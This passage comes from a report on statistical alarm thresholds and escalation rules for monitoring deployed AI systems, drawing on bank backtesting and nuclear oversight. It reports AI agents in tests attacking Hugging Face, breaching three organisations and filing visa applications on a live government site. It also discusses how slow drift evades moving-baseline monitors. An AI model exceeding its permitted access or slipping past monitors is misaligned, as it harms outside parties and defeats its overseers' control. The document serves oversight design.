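The company can also detect the smaller rise sooner without grading more conversations. An alarm that looks at one week at a time ignores the weeks before it, so ten slightly high weeks in a row count for nothing. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here *x*(*t*) is this week's number of breaches, *k* is a reference value, and *S*(*t*) is the running total. Each week the company adds the amount by which the count exceeds *k*, or subtracts the shortfall, but never lets the total fall below zero. Without that floor, a long run of good weeks would push the total so far below zero that it could hide a later rise in breaches.

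The usual choice for *k* is halfway between the normal average and the average the company wants to catch. For a rise from 30 to 36, that is 33. In his lecture slides Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that the halfway point catches the target shift faster than any other choice with the same false alarm rate. In a normal week the total tends to fall by 3, and after the rise it tends to grow by 3. The company raises the alarm when the total reaches 27. Nine invented weeks after such a rise might look like this:

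| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 34 | 38 | 31 | 40 | 36 | 33 | 37 | 35 | 41 |
| Running total | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 28 |

No single week comes close to 47, but the total passes 27 in the ninth week. The total also gives an estimate of the new average. It has been above zero for nine weeks and is now 28, so the average is about 33 + 28/9, or 36.

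Over many repetitions, the two rules compare as follows.

| Rule | False alarm, average still 30 | Delay, rise to 36 | Delay, rise to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week at 47 or more | About once in 8 years | About 22 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| CUSUM, *k* = 33, alarm at 27 | About once in 17 years | About 9 weeks | Just under 3 weeks |

The CUSUM figures come from an approximation that treats the running total as a random walk, and the 17-year figure could be off by a year or two either way. Lowering the alarm level from 27 to about 23 would bring false alarms back to one every eight years and cut the time needed to detect the smaller rise to about eight weeks.

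The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives similar results for ordinary measurements. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay is 43.89 observations with limits at three standard deviations and 10.38 with a CUSUM. The single-week rule does better in the chatbot example because a rise from 30 to 36 is slightly more than one standard deviation, and because counts vary more as their average grows. For a shift of three standard deviations, the fixed limits are faster, with an average delay of 2.00 observations compared with 2.57 for the CUSUM. According to the chapter, engineers therefore often run both charts at once.

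Very small changes remain hard to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM to monitor companies that run open-weight models for customers, in case one that passed an earlier check gets worse. In its analysis, the detection delay grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. A developer therefore has to decide what size of change matters before designing the alarm. If a 5% rise in breaches would be serious, 10,000 conversations a week are too few.

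### The Basel traffic lights

Banking supervisors derive a threshold from a stated tolerance. A bank that uses its own model to calculate how much capital it needs must estimate each day a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then count the exceptions, the days in the past year when the loss exceeded the estimate. Over 250 trading days, a sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The rule dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and its current form divides the results into three zones.

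The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability that a bank lands in each zone, depending on how often its losses really exceed the estimate. The table below shows these probabilities.

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
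| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions still has a 43.9% chance of a green result. Lowering the boundary would catch more unsound models, but it would also fail more sound ones. If a single exception were enough to fail, 91.9% of sound models would fail. The Committee found no cut-off that kept both errors low, so it rejected a single threshold. In the amber zone, where the evidence fits both a sound and an unsound model, supervisors are supposed to ask the bank for more information before they act.

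The consequences grow with the number of exceptions. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the multiplier that helps determine a bank's capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and reaches 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. The 13% step from 1.50 to 1.70 reflects the correction a bank would need after five exceptions in 250 days, which suggest that losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its estimate by about 13% or 14% to get back to 1%. The Committee made some allowance for real losses being more extreme than a bell curve predicts.

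Two of the smaller rules would suit AI developers. If a bank cannot calculate its loss or its estimate for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing from a broken system. Under a similar rule, a developer whose monitoring failed for a week would have to count that week as a breach. The bank must also document and explain every exception, including those in the green zone.

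Suppose a developer promised that no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts would succeed, and had testers make 250 fresh attempts each quarter. The Basel table would apply unchanged if the attempts were independent. A safeguard that let 2% of attempts through would still get a green result in 44% of quarters. With 1,000 attempts a quarter, and an amber zone starting at 15 successes by the same rule, it would get a green result in about 10%.

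The bank analogy has limits. The count tests whether a bank estimates its losses accurately, not whether they are tolerable, and banks get a clear result every day. Banks also have a reason to understate their risk when they are close to a boundary, and *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2015) found signs that they do.

### Soft flags and hard flags

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a similar intermediate zone for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The paper starts from the fact that a threshold often has to guide two decisions, whether someone should check the system and whether to switch it off. Checking takes little effort and does no lasting harm, so a company can do it on weak evidence.

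One indicator tracks the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts. Software converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The baseline is the average of these lists over a set of approved examples, and drift is the distance between that baseline and the average for the latest 100 pieces. The first threshold is the distance an unchanged agent would exceed in only a chosen share of cases, 5% for the riskiest agents. Crossing it raises a soft flag, and a person reads a sample of the recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. A distance of more than 1.5 times the threshold raises a hard flag, which takes the agent and every agent that depends on it out of service. The same happens if nobody resolves a soft flag within two days for the riskiest agents or 14 days for the least risky.

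The evidence for this scheme comes entirely from a simulation. Narayanan and Nagaraj generated artificial data for 17 agents and gave seven of them a large drift. All seven scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold and received hard flags, while the other ten stayed below it. No agent scored in the soft zone, so the simulation did not test the part of the scheme meant for doubtful cases.

It did expose a mistake that a real company could easily make. For the riskiest agents, the baseline averages 500 examples and the live figure averages 100. A common shortcut sets the threshold by splitting the 500 examples into two halves and measuring how far apart their averages are. But an average over 250 examples varies less than an average over 100, so the halves lie closer together than a baseline and a live sample would. The expected scatter is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves and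 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the real comparison. With the shortcut, about 90% of the riskiest agents that had not changed got a soft flag, instead of the intended 5%. Drawing test samples of the same sizes as the real ones fixed the problem.

The chatbot company could add a soft flag to its weekly count at two standard deviations, or 41 breaches. Chance alone would trigger it about once every 31 weeks, and staff would then spend a day or so reading conversations. But the flag would catch a rise to 36 in four to five weeks on average, sooner than the CUSUM does. The gap between the soft and hard flags has to reflect how much the particular indicator varies. Reusing the factor of 1.5 here would put the hard flag at 62 breaches, more than double the normal count.

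### When the normal count is zero

None of these methods works for breaches so severe and rare that a normal sample contains none. The company can then only estimate an upper limit on the true rate. If a breach occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the sample contains no breaches, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

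If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains no severe breaches, the 95% upper limit on the rate of severe breaches is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a company with ten million conversations a week would have 3,000 severe breaches a week and a 5% chance of finding none in its sample. "No serious incidents found" is therefore a weak claim unless the company also reports how many conversations it graded. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need to grade three million conversations without finding a severe breach, which would take almost six years at 10,000 a week. The company would have replaced the model several times by then, and clean samples from an old model don't count towards the limit for a new one.

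The limit also holds only if the grader detects every breach. If it detects only 90% of breaches, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 3.3/*n*. Even with perfect detection, a single confirmed breach raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

For such breaches, the sensible threshold is one confirmed case. Each should trigger an investigation, because waiting for a pattern means allowing more harm. Filters and red-teaming will find more cases than a random sample, but the rule of three does not apply to their results, because a thousand failed attacks limit only the estimated success rate of similar attacks, and a real attacker may try something else.

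### Many indicators at once

A developer that watches many indicators will get false alarms far more often than the one every eight years expected from a single indicator. OpenAI measured 20 kinds of bad behaviour in its work on simulated deployment. A company that tracked 20 behaviours in each of five products would have 100 weekly counts. If each count has a 1 in 400 chance of a false alarm each week and the counts vary independently, at least one will give a false alarm every four to five weeks on average.

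The company could raise every threshold until false alarms across all 100 counts fall back to one every eight years. A count that normally averages 30 would then need an alarm at 56. But the company would on average take about 16 weeks to notice a jump to 45, up from two or three weeks, and about 16 years to notice a rise to 36.

An experiment on language models shows the same trade-off. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines how models' answers worsen as a conversation gets longer. In one replay of sessions, the thresholds allowed a 5% chance of any false alarm across a family of tests. With those thresholds, the best configuration detected only 6.7% of the changes, hardly more than the false alarm rate.

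Checking an alarm against new data is often better than raising the threshold. When one of the 100 counts reaches 47, the company can draw another 10,000 conversations from the same week and require at least 40 breaches in the second sample. A chance alarm would pass that check about one time in 20, while a real jump to 45 would pass about four times in five. The company can also vary the thresholds by the severity of the harm, with tight ones for help with weapons and looser ones for invented sources. It should set these rules in advance, because someone who looks through 100 charts after an incident will find one that seems to have predicted it.

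### When the series itself changes

All these calculations assume that the weekly figures measure the same thing over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several sources of change in a deployed system: users' prompts, the model, the documents and tools it draws on, user feedback, and the refusal policy. Any of these, or a new grader, could cause a jump in the count, and only some of these causes involve a broken commitment.

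Changes in who uses the product are easy to mistake for drift. Suppose the chatbot invents sources in 0.2% of consumer conversations and 0.6% of business conversations, and businesses account for a quarter of the traffic. The average is 0.3%, or 30 breaches in 10,000 conversations. If businesses grow to half of the traffic, the count rises to 40 although the chatbot behaves exactly as before. The CUSUM would raise an alarm in about a month. To separate a change in users from a change in behavior, the company can calculate the rate for each group and combine them with the old weights, which would again give 30. It should publish both figures, since the public is still getting more invented sources.

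Safety classifiers have the same problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested methods that monitor a classifier's scores for signs that its traffic has changed. In a simulation, a CUSUM could detect a change that affected only 4% of the traffic, though slowly. But the false alarm rate of another detector, which compares whole distributions of scores, rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when it was moved to a different mix of traffic. Resetting its threshold on a representative sample of production data reduced the rate to 2.6%. The CUSUM raised false alarms constantly in one run, but in another run of nominally the same experiment its false alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. The paper reports both results and does not claim that the CUSUM is robust.

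A threshold tuned on one model may also fail on the next. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* developed its alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule detected the planned drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold rule on another signal detected the drift in 11 and 16 of those conversations, but gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations in which nothing had changed. The samples are small, but the failures are too large to be explained by chance alone.

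For this reason, Narayanan and Nagaraj want a company to suspend an agent whenever the supplier updates the underlying model, and to build a new baseline before the agent returns to work. That may suit a bank with 17 agents, but a developer whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users won't switch it off for weeks to collect a baseline. It could instead run the old and new models on the same conversations before the change. If the old model gives 30 breaches and the new one 38, the developer knows the update caused the increase and has to decide whether 38 is acceptable before making it the new baseline.

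### A baseline that keeps moving

Resetting a baseline can hide drift. Suppose the average number of breaches starts at 30 and rises by one each quarter, and the company resets its baseline every quarter to the previous quarter's average. After three years the average is 42, which is 40% higher. But the single-week alarm only compares each quarter with the one before, so its chance of going off in any given week has stayed at around 0.5%. A CUSUM that kept the original baseline of 30 would probably have gone off in about a year.

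Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt studied this problem in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another. A fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. A baseline that moved with the recent past avoided those alarms and still caught an agent that turned hostile quickly. It mostly missed one that turned hostile slowly, because the baseline shifted as the damage accumulated. They proved that a sufficiently patient attacker can always evade a moving baseline of the kind they studied, and they conjecture that every monitor has the same trade-off between flagging legitimate change and missing slow attacks. A company that makes many small concessions to cost or speed would produce the same gradual curve without any attacker.

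Advice on which baseline to use therefore conflicts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* recommends a rolling baseline for long deployments, where harmless changes in traffic would otherwise set off alarms. Eide and Holt (2026), writing about robots in *ARC-2*, want to keep the original baseline. They treat the robot's state when it passed certification as a permanent reference, and measure its distance from that state for as long as it operates. The operator can replace the reference only by certifying the robot again, and the new test must include every confirmed failure that led to the recertification. If the surroundings have changed but the robot has not, they consider the old reference invalid and call for a new certification or a revised description of where the robot may work. Their proposal is conceptual and has not been tested.

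A developer can keep both baselines, since the second takes little extra storage and computation. The rolling one catches sudden faults such as Grok's, and the fixed one shows how far the system has moved since the developer made its promise. The fixed baseline is useful only if the developer records the date of each reset, the old and new values, the reason, and the name of the person who approved it. Anyone who read the record could then see if the baseline had been reset twelve times in three years, always in the same direction.

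Even the first baseline may be wrong. In the experiments on conversation history, the models' decline began with the first turn, before the period meant to define normal behaviour. Likewise, a chatbot whose safeguards were already weaker at launch than the developer had promised would produce steady, reassuring measurements. The developer can check for this by comparing the first weeks of live data with the rate it predicted before release, or with any number in the promise itself.

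## What happens when a threshold is crossed

Even after the imaginary company's weekly count passes 47 and a second sample confirms the rise, the chatbot will keep inventing sources until someone decides to act. That decision is easy to put off unless someone has written down who makes it, by when, and what must follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most complete working set of such rules, the Reactor Oversight Process, which it has used since 2000 to supervise about a hundred power reactors.

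### Four colours for a power plant

Every quarter, the companies that run the reactors calculate performance indicators and send them to the NRC. The indicators cover, among other things, unplanned shutdowns, cooling water leaks, safety equipment failures, emergency drills and radioactive releases. NRC staff compare each figure with fixed thresholds and publish the result as green, white, yellow or red, except for security results, which stay secret. As the NRC's *ROP Framework* explains, inspectors also visit the plants, and some work there permanently. They grade their findings using the same four colours.

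The NRC based the edge of the green band on plants' past performance. An industry group supplied the highest value each plant had recorded for every indicator, and the NRC chose a round number that left about 95% of plants in green, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024). It decided against a common alternative, the average plus two standard deviations, because a few very bad plants could raise that limit for everyone. For example, if 19 of 20 plants have one breakdown a year and the last has 20, the alternative puts the limit at about 10 breakdowns. If the worst plant instead has 40, that limit rises to about 20, while the 95% rule keeps the limit just above one.

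The other two boundaries come from risk models, which estimate how often a plant's equipment could fail in a combination that damages the reactor core. Analysts worsened an indicator in the model until the expected frequency of core damage rose by 1 in 100,000 per year, and used that value as the boundary between white and yellow. The boundary between yellow and red is an increase of 1 in 10,000 per year. If 100 reactors were all at the white-yellow boundary, there would be about one extra damaged core every thousand years on average, compared with one every century if they were all at the yellow-red boundary.

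For some indicators, even a large change barely affected the result in certain risk models, so the NRC based the thresholds on existing legal limits or its staff's judgement instead. The counts of unplanned power changes and of safety system failures have no yellow or red band, because nobody could tie them directly to risk. The NRC kept them because they had tracked plant performance well and it considers them leading indicators of more serious trouble.

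### From a colour to a response

The Action Matrix is a five-column table that specifies what the plant and the regulator must each do. The version below is simplified from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023). An "input" is either an indicator or an inspection finding.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All inputs green | Routine inspections only |
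| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white inputs | Reviews the plant's own analysis of the cause and its repairs |
| 3. Degraded performance | Three white inputs or one yellow in the same area | Also assesses for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple or repeated degradation | One red input, several yellow ones, or a long-running problem plus another white | Inspects the whole organisation, records the plant's promises in a formal letter, and may order a shutdown |
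| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the company to run the plant safely | Orders a shutdown |

More senior officials take over as a plant moves into higher-numbered columns. A divisional director can hold the meetings for a plant with one white input, but the head of the regional office holds them for a plant in column 3. NRC staff tried to find objective criteria for column 5 and gave up, so the agency's senior managers still use their judgement to decide whether to close a plant.

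A plant leaves its column only after it passes a follow-up inspection. An indicator can return to green while the cause of the problem remains. Until 2023, an indicator that had returned to green no longer counted towards moving the plant into a worse column. The NRC now opens a finding of the same colour whenever an indicator crosses a threshold, and keeps it open until the plant passes the inspection. The imaginary chatbot company would need the same rule, because its running total can fall back to zero after a few weeks with nothing new to count, before anyone has found the fault.

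NRC staff may also do more or less than the matrix prescribes. Only the agency's most senior official can approve such a deviation, and the commissioners hear about it at their yearly meeting on plant performance. The matrix has also become looser over time. In 2016 the NRC raised the number of white inputs that put a plant in column 3 from two to three, after a risk analysis found that three white inputs were closer in risk to one yellow. In 2014 it had lengthened the time a problem could last before it counted as repeated, from more than four quarters to more than five, partly because regional offices struggled to finish their inspections in time. The NRC published its reasons for both changes, so outsiders can see that the first was based on risk and the second partly on the regulator's workload.

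Inspectors check the figures that plants submit. According to a later NRC review, in 2002 they found two errors large enough to move an indicator across a threshold. One plant had wrongly assessed the accuracy of its emergency notification forms, and its drill indicator went from green to white after it corrected the data. At the other, inspectors questioned why the company had left out hours when emergency power was unavailable during monthly tests. The NRC now generally reserves fines for offences such as wilful misreporting or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. A plant that honestly reports a white indicator faces more inspections but normally no fine.

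The process is slow by software standards. The regional office reviews the figures within five weeks of the end of each quarter, so about 18 weeks could pass before it reviews a fault that occurred on the first day of a quarter. Inspectors can act sooner on what they see themselves. Grok's fault lasted 16 hours, so a quarterly indicator could only have recorded it after it was over.

### What the colours missed

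Before it adopted the indicators, the NRC compared them with its earlier judgements of 17 reactors. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones, but were less effective with those in the middle. Some plants had design problems, for which nobody had a valid indicator. In a separate test, the indicator for radioactive releases turned white at only four of the 11 plants with poor records, and at none of the six with good records.

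Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, was in the average group of those 17. All its indicators and inspection findings were green in the NRC's *Annual Assessment Letter* (2001) of 31 May, so the agency planned only routine inspections there for the next year. On 5 March 2002 the operator discovered that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining, not designed for the task, still held the pressure. A month later the NRC held a public meeting on the plant's previous year, in which it had rated Davis-Besse among the best in the country, according to *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). UCS is an advocacy group that has followed the scheme since its pilot.

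The NRC did have an indicator for leaks of cooling water, with thresholds based on the legal limit for leakage, and Davis-Besse stayed under that limit. The thresholds applied only to the amount of water that leaked, though the damage also depended on where it went. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* notes that tests had shown that acid from leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure could eat away steel at around four inches a year.

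The plant's maintenance records contained better evidence. Staff normally changed the filters in a radiation monitor once a month. From late 1998, acid deposits clogged them so badly that staff changed them every week or two, and at times every day. Rust appeared on the filters in May 1999. Staff also cleaned the air coolers 17 times in about six months. The operator blamed a change to the pipework and reversed it in May 1999, but the clogging continued. Counting filter changes would therefore have revealed a problem almost three years before the discovery. NRC inspectors and some of their managers knew about many of these signs. The task force concluded that the agency had failed to connect them, partly because it regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer.

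The chairman of a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee called the green results "entirely wrong" at a hearing (*A Review of the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, 2006). A witness from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the oversight process had not worked as planned. Both also credited the NRC with improvements since. According to the NRC's guidance, the indicators do not cover every aspect of a plant, and a few serious events may come with little or no warning. On that view, inspectors should have caught the corrosion, but the indicators influenced where inspectors went. The task force found that nearby plants with known problems had taken priority while inspector posts at Davis-Besse were vacant. Fewer inspections led to fewer findings, which made the plant look even better.

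The NRC's use of discretion delayed the discovery further. After other reactors of the same design developed cracks, the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling in the spring. NRC staff began to draft an order to shut the reactor down, but after the operator supplied more information they let it run until 16 February 2002. GAO (2004) investigated whether that decision had been credible. In its reply, the NRC (2004) denied GAO's claim that the NRC's own estimate of the risk had exceeded the levels it normally accepts. The NRC also noted that the Department of Justice was investigating whether the operator's information had been complete and accurate.

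UCS argues that a shortage of inspectors still influences the colours. In an average quarter, each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside column 1, which UCS suggests may be as many as each office could handle. UCS calls part of its evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. A simpler explanation for its figures is that the regions had plants of similar quality, since between 19% and 25% of the reactors in each region were outside column 1.

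UCS's complaint about the indicators is better founded. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) counted 156 results outside green in more than 30,000 reports over five years, or about 0.5%. UCS concludes that the indicators do not move plants out of column 1 and that inspections decide almost everything. This somewhat overstates the case, because 156 results in 20 quarters is about eight a quarter, and one white result is enough to move a plant. But an indicator that is green 99.5% of the time does little to distinguish between plants. In an NRC survey, public interest groups said the indicators lagged behind events and gave a false sense of security, while industry respondents were mostly positive. The NRC responded by planning a better measure of leakage.

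The NRC also tried to add a leading indicator after Davis-Besse. It began to look for inspection findings with a common cause, such as poor decision-making, and flagged plants that had at least four in a year. In 2014 its staff checked the results, concluded that the flag did not precede a decline in performance, and raised the threshold to six. Some of the leading indicators that AI developers choose by intuition will probably fail in the same way.

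UCS does regard one case as a success. When results at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona began to worsen, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies. The matrix required more inspections regardless of this explanation, and they turned up more problems, which moved the plant further to the right in the matrix. The owner eventually replaced the senior managers, and performance recovered.

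### Who decides at an AI developer

Google's alert thresholds resemble the edge of the green band. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets a lower alert threshold ahead of each. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels, which concerns substantial help with serious attacks. Google kept the model available. Its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models stated that the model had not reached the level itself, and that the company would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

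Requiring a response plan after an alert is a reasonable use of an early warning, but Google commits to less than column 2 of the NRC's matrix requires. Under the February 2025 version of the framework, Google's own safety and compliance councils review and approve the plan. The framework sets no deadline for the plan and doesn't require an outsider to confirm that Google carried it out before the alert can lapse.

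Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk, though the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

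Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its Risk Report. In all three companies, the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed are also responsible for the product. NRC officials can misjudge a plant's safety, as they did at Davis-Besse, but they do not lose revenue when they close a plant.

These rules also mainly cover capability before release. A developer could write a matrix for safeguards in use, and the imaginary chatbot company might adopt the one below.

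| Trigger | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator crosses its soft flag | Owner of the indicator | Read a sample of conversations within two days |
| One indicator crosses its hard threshold | Head of safeguards | Find the cause within a week and tell an executive outside the product team |
| Three hard thresholds in a quarter, or one that stays open for a month | Chief executive | Stop new releases of the product and inform the board |
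| One confirmed case of help with a mass-casualty weapon | Engineer on duty | Switch off the affected feature at once, without asking permission |

Three rules from the NRC would make the table harder to evade. An alarm would stay open until someone outside the product team had confirmed the repair. Only one named person could approve an exception, and the board would see a list of exceptions every year. The last row gives authority to the engineer on duty because a fault at 11 p.m. must be dealt with before a committee could meet. The numbers in the table are guesses, and the company would have to revise them after collecting a year of records.

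### What the law requires developers to report

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The table shows these requirements as of late November 2026. The New York details come from Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and most of the other details come from the texts of the laws and the EU's code of practice.

| Law | What to report | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
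|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

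If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert an authority that can intervene, such as the police. Large developers must also send both states a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In New York, the public can report suspected incidents too, through a portal that the state opened on 10 November. Developers must register there before the law takes effect.

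Illinois's SB 315 resembles these laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

The EU's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. Developers that sign the code of practice promise a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, but developers that have not signed it must also report without undue delay.

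A deadline applies only to an incident that fits the definition, and California's is narrow. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
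- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur before anyone is hurt. The first three are lagging indicators.

The federal government has asked for more but with less legal force. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later it put a defence official in charge of designing a process for such reports (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The task force called disclosure a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of the demand did not specify how compliance would be checked or what the penalty would be. Proposals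 in Congress for mandatory reporting have not become law.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the department could try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. By comparison, the NRC can order a shutdown once it lacks reasonable assurance that a company will run its nuclear plant safely, without having to predict a particular disaster.

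### The incidents of 2026

Three cases from 2026 show what takes up the time between an incident and a public account of it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage give the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for the three breached organisations. Hoefer and UA.News describe the visa applications.

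| Incident | Where it arose | Event | Developer knew | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Cybersecurity test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Misconfigured cybersecurity tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications on a live US government website | Test of form-filling | One in May, 19 in August | By October | October |

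All three arose in testing, so the indicators in the previous sections, which are based on samples of customer conversations, would have missed them. A company could report no breaches by its chatbot in the same week that a model under test attacked another company. Developers therefore need separate indicators for tests, training and internal use.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a company establishes that an incident happened, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. If the law had been in force and had covered the attack, a deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 23 July. The EU code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. But by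 20 July, nine days had already passed since the attack began, and a shorter legal deadline would not have reduced that delay.

No reporting deadline applied in California because state officials said the attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That is unsurprising, since the state's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited in scope. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies attacked, rather than through mandatory reporting systems.

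A useful indicator for the Hugging Face case would have been the number of connections from a test environment to outside addresses that the test's designers had not approved. A properly isolated test should make none, so the threshold is one. An automatic alarm could have alerted OpenAI on 11 July, assuming that the environment recorded such connections reliably and that someone was on duty to respond. OpenAI would also have learned from the alarm whose agents were responsible, which remained unclear until 20 July.

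Anthropic disclosed its breaches of the three organisations up to almost four months after they happened. Because the tests were misconfigured, a key control indicator could have worked even earlier. It would track the share of tests whose isolation someone other than their designer has checked before they begin, and any value below 100% would stop the next test from starting. A second indicator, the age of the oldest unreviewed test log, would limit how long a missed fault could last. With a threshold of seven days, a reviewer would have read April's logs by early May. Neither indicator guarantees that the person checking would notice the fault.

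The visa applications suggest that acting on a single case is worthwhile. The model filed one application in May and 19 in August. None was processed, and the State Department said its systems were not compromised, so a threshold based on damage would not have been crossed. If Anthropic had set an alarm for any form that a model under test submitted to a live website, it could have looked for the cause in May, after the first application. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. No outsider could have calculated this indicator, because a test model's outgoing traffic appears only in the developer's own logs.

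## How self-reported figures come to mislead

To publish a breach rate, a developer has to define a breach, choose a denominator, decide which records to include, run a detector, set a cutoff date and choose which results to release. A mistake or a convenient choice at any of these steps can make the rate look better than it is, and outsiders see only the final number. AI developers have barely begun to publish such rates, so the evidence below comes mostly from social networks, banks and a self-driving car company.

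### Two counts of the same decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large social networks to send a public database a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, and to publish periodic reports with the totals. The totals should match the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for the eight largest networks in the EU in the second half of 2025, the first period covered by the EU's common templates for the reports. The table shows how many decisions each network took on its own initiative to enforce its own rules.

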